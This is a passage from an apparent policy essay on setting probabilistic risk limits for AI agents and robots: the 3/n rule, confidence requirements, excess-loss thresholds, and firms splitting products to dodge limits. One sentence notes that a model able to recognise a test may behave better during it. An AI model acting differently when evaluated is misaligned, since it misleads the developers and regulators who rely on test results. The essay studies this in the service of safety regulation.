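The statistics don't suit misuse well either. The 3/n rule assumes that test runs are a random sample of what will happen later, but an attacker searches for one prompt that works and then repeats it. The probability of a biological attack also depends on people's intentions, which test runs cannot measure. Capability thresholds may work better for misuse, while the candidate limit would apply to what an agent does by itself. Even for an agent's own actions, a model that can recognise a test may behave better during it. Developers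 following the EU code must minimise this risk in their evaluations, but a confidence level calculated from test runs does not account for it.

Risk scores can also create a false sense of precision, as Ziosi and colleagues warn. They note that there is no relevant historical data on loss of control. A developer could therefore meet a 1 per cent limit with an estimate that is little more than a guess. Verbal ratings do not avoid the problem, because people may mean different probabilities by "unlikely". Publishing a range and the evidence behind it would help, though a wide range would often fail to show with the required confidence that the risk is within the limit.

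The chosen levels can miss some risks. A robot that does exactly $100 of damage on one trip in ten, and none on the others, has a mean of 10 and no excess over 100, so it passes. Adding a limit of 5 on the expected excess over 20 would exclude this robot, which has an expected excess of 8 at that level, and would still admit A and D. Each extra level makes the rule more like second-order dominance, but the designer then has another number to justify.

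A company could also divide its fleet into ten products and claim a 1 per cent chance of fire for each, which allows an almost 10 per cent chance of at least one fire. The regulator would have to set a total limit for the company or the country and divide it up. Adding up different kinds of harm is harder. Ziosi and colleagues point out that companies' policies rarely state how to combine separate risks, and that discrimination or lost privacy may not be measurable on the same scale as physical damage. Such harms would need their own limits.

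The confidence requirement would reject some safe systems. Policy A always costs 10, so it meets the limit on the mean, but any margin for sampling error would push its upper bound above 10. Developers would have to stay well below each limit or pay for much longer tests, which favours large companies. For the most severe catastrophes, even a perfectly safe agent could fail the requirement if its developer had no evidence beyond a clean test record. A regulator could accept weaker evidence for a small trial with a hard cap on damage and require more as the deployment grows, but a trial offers little protection against a disaster that can happen in a single run.
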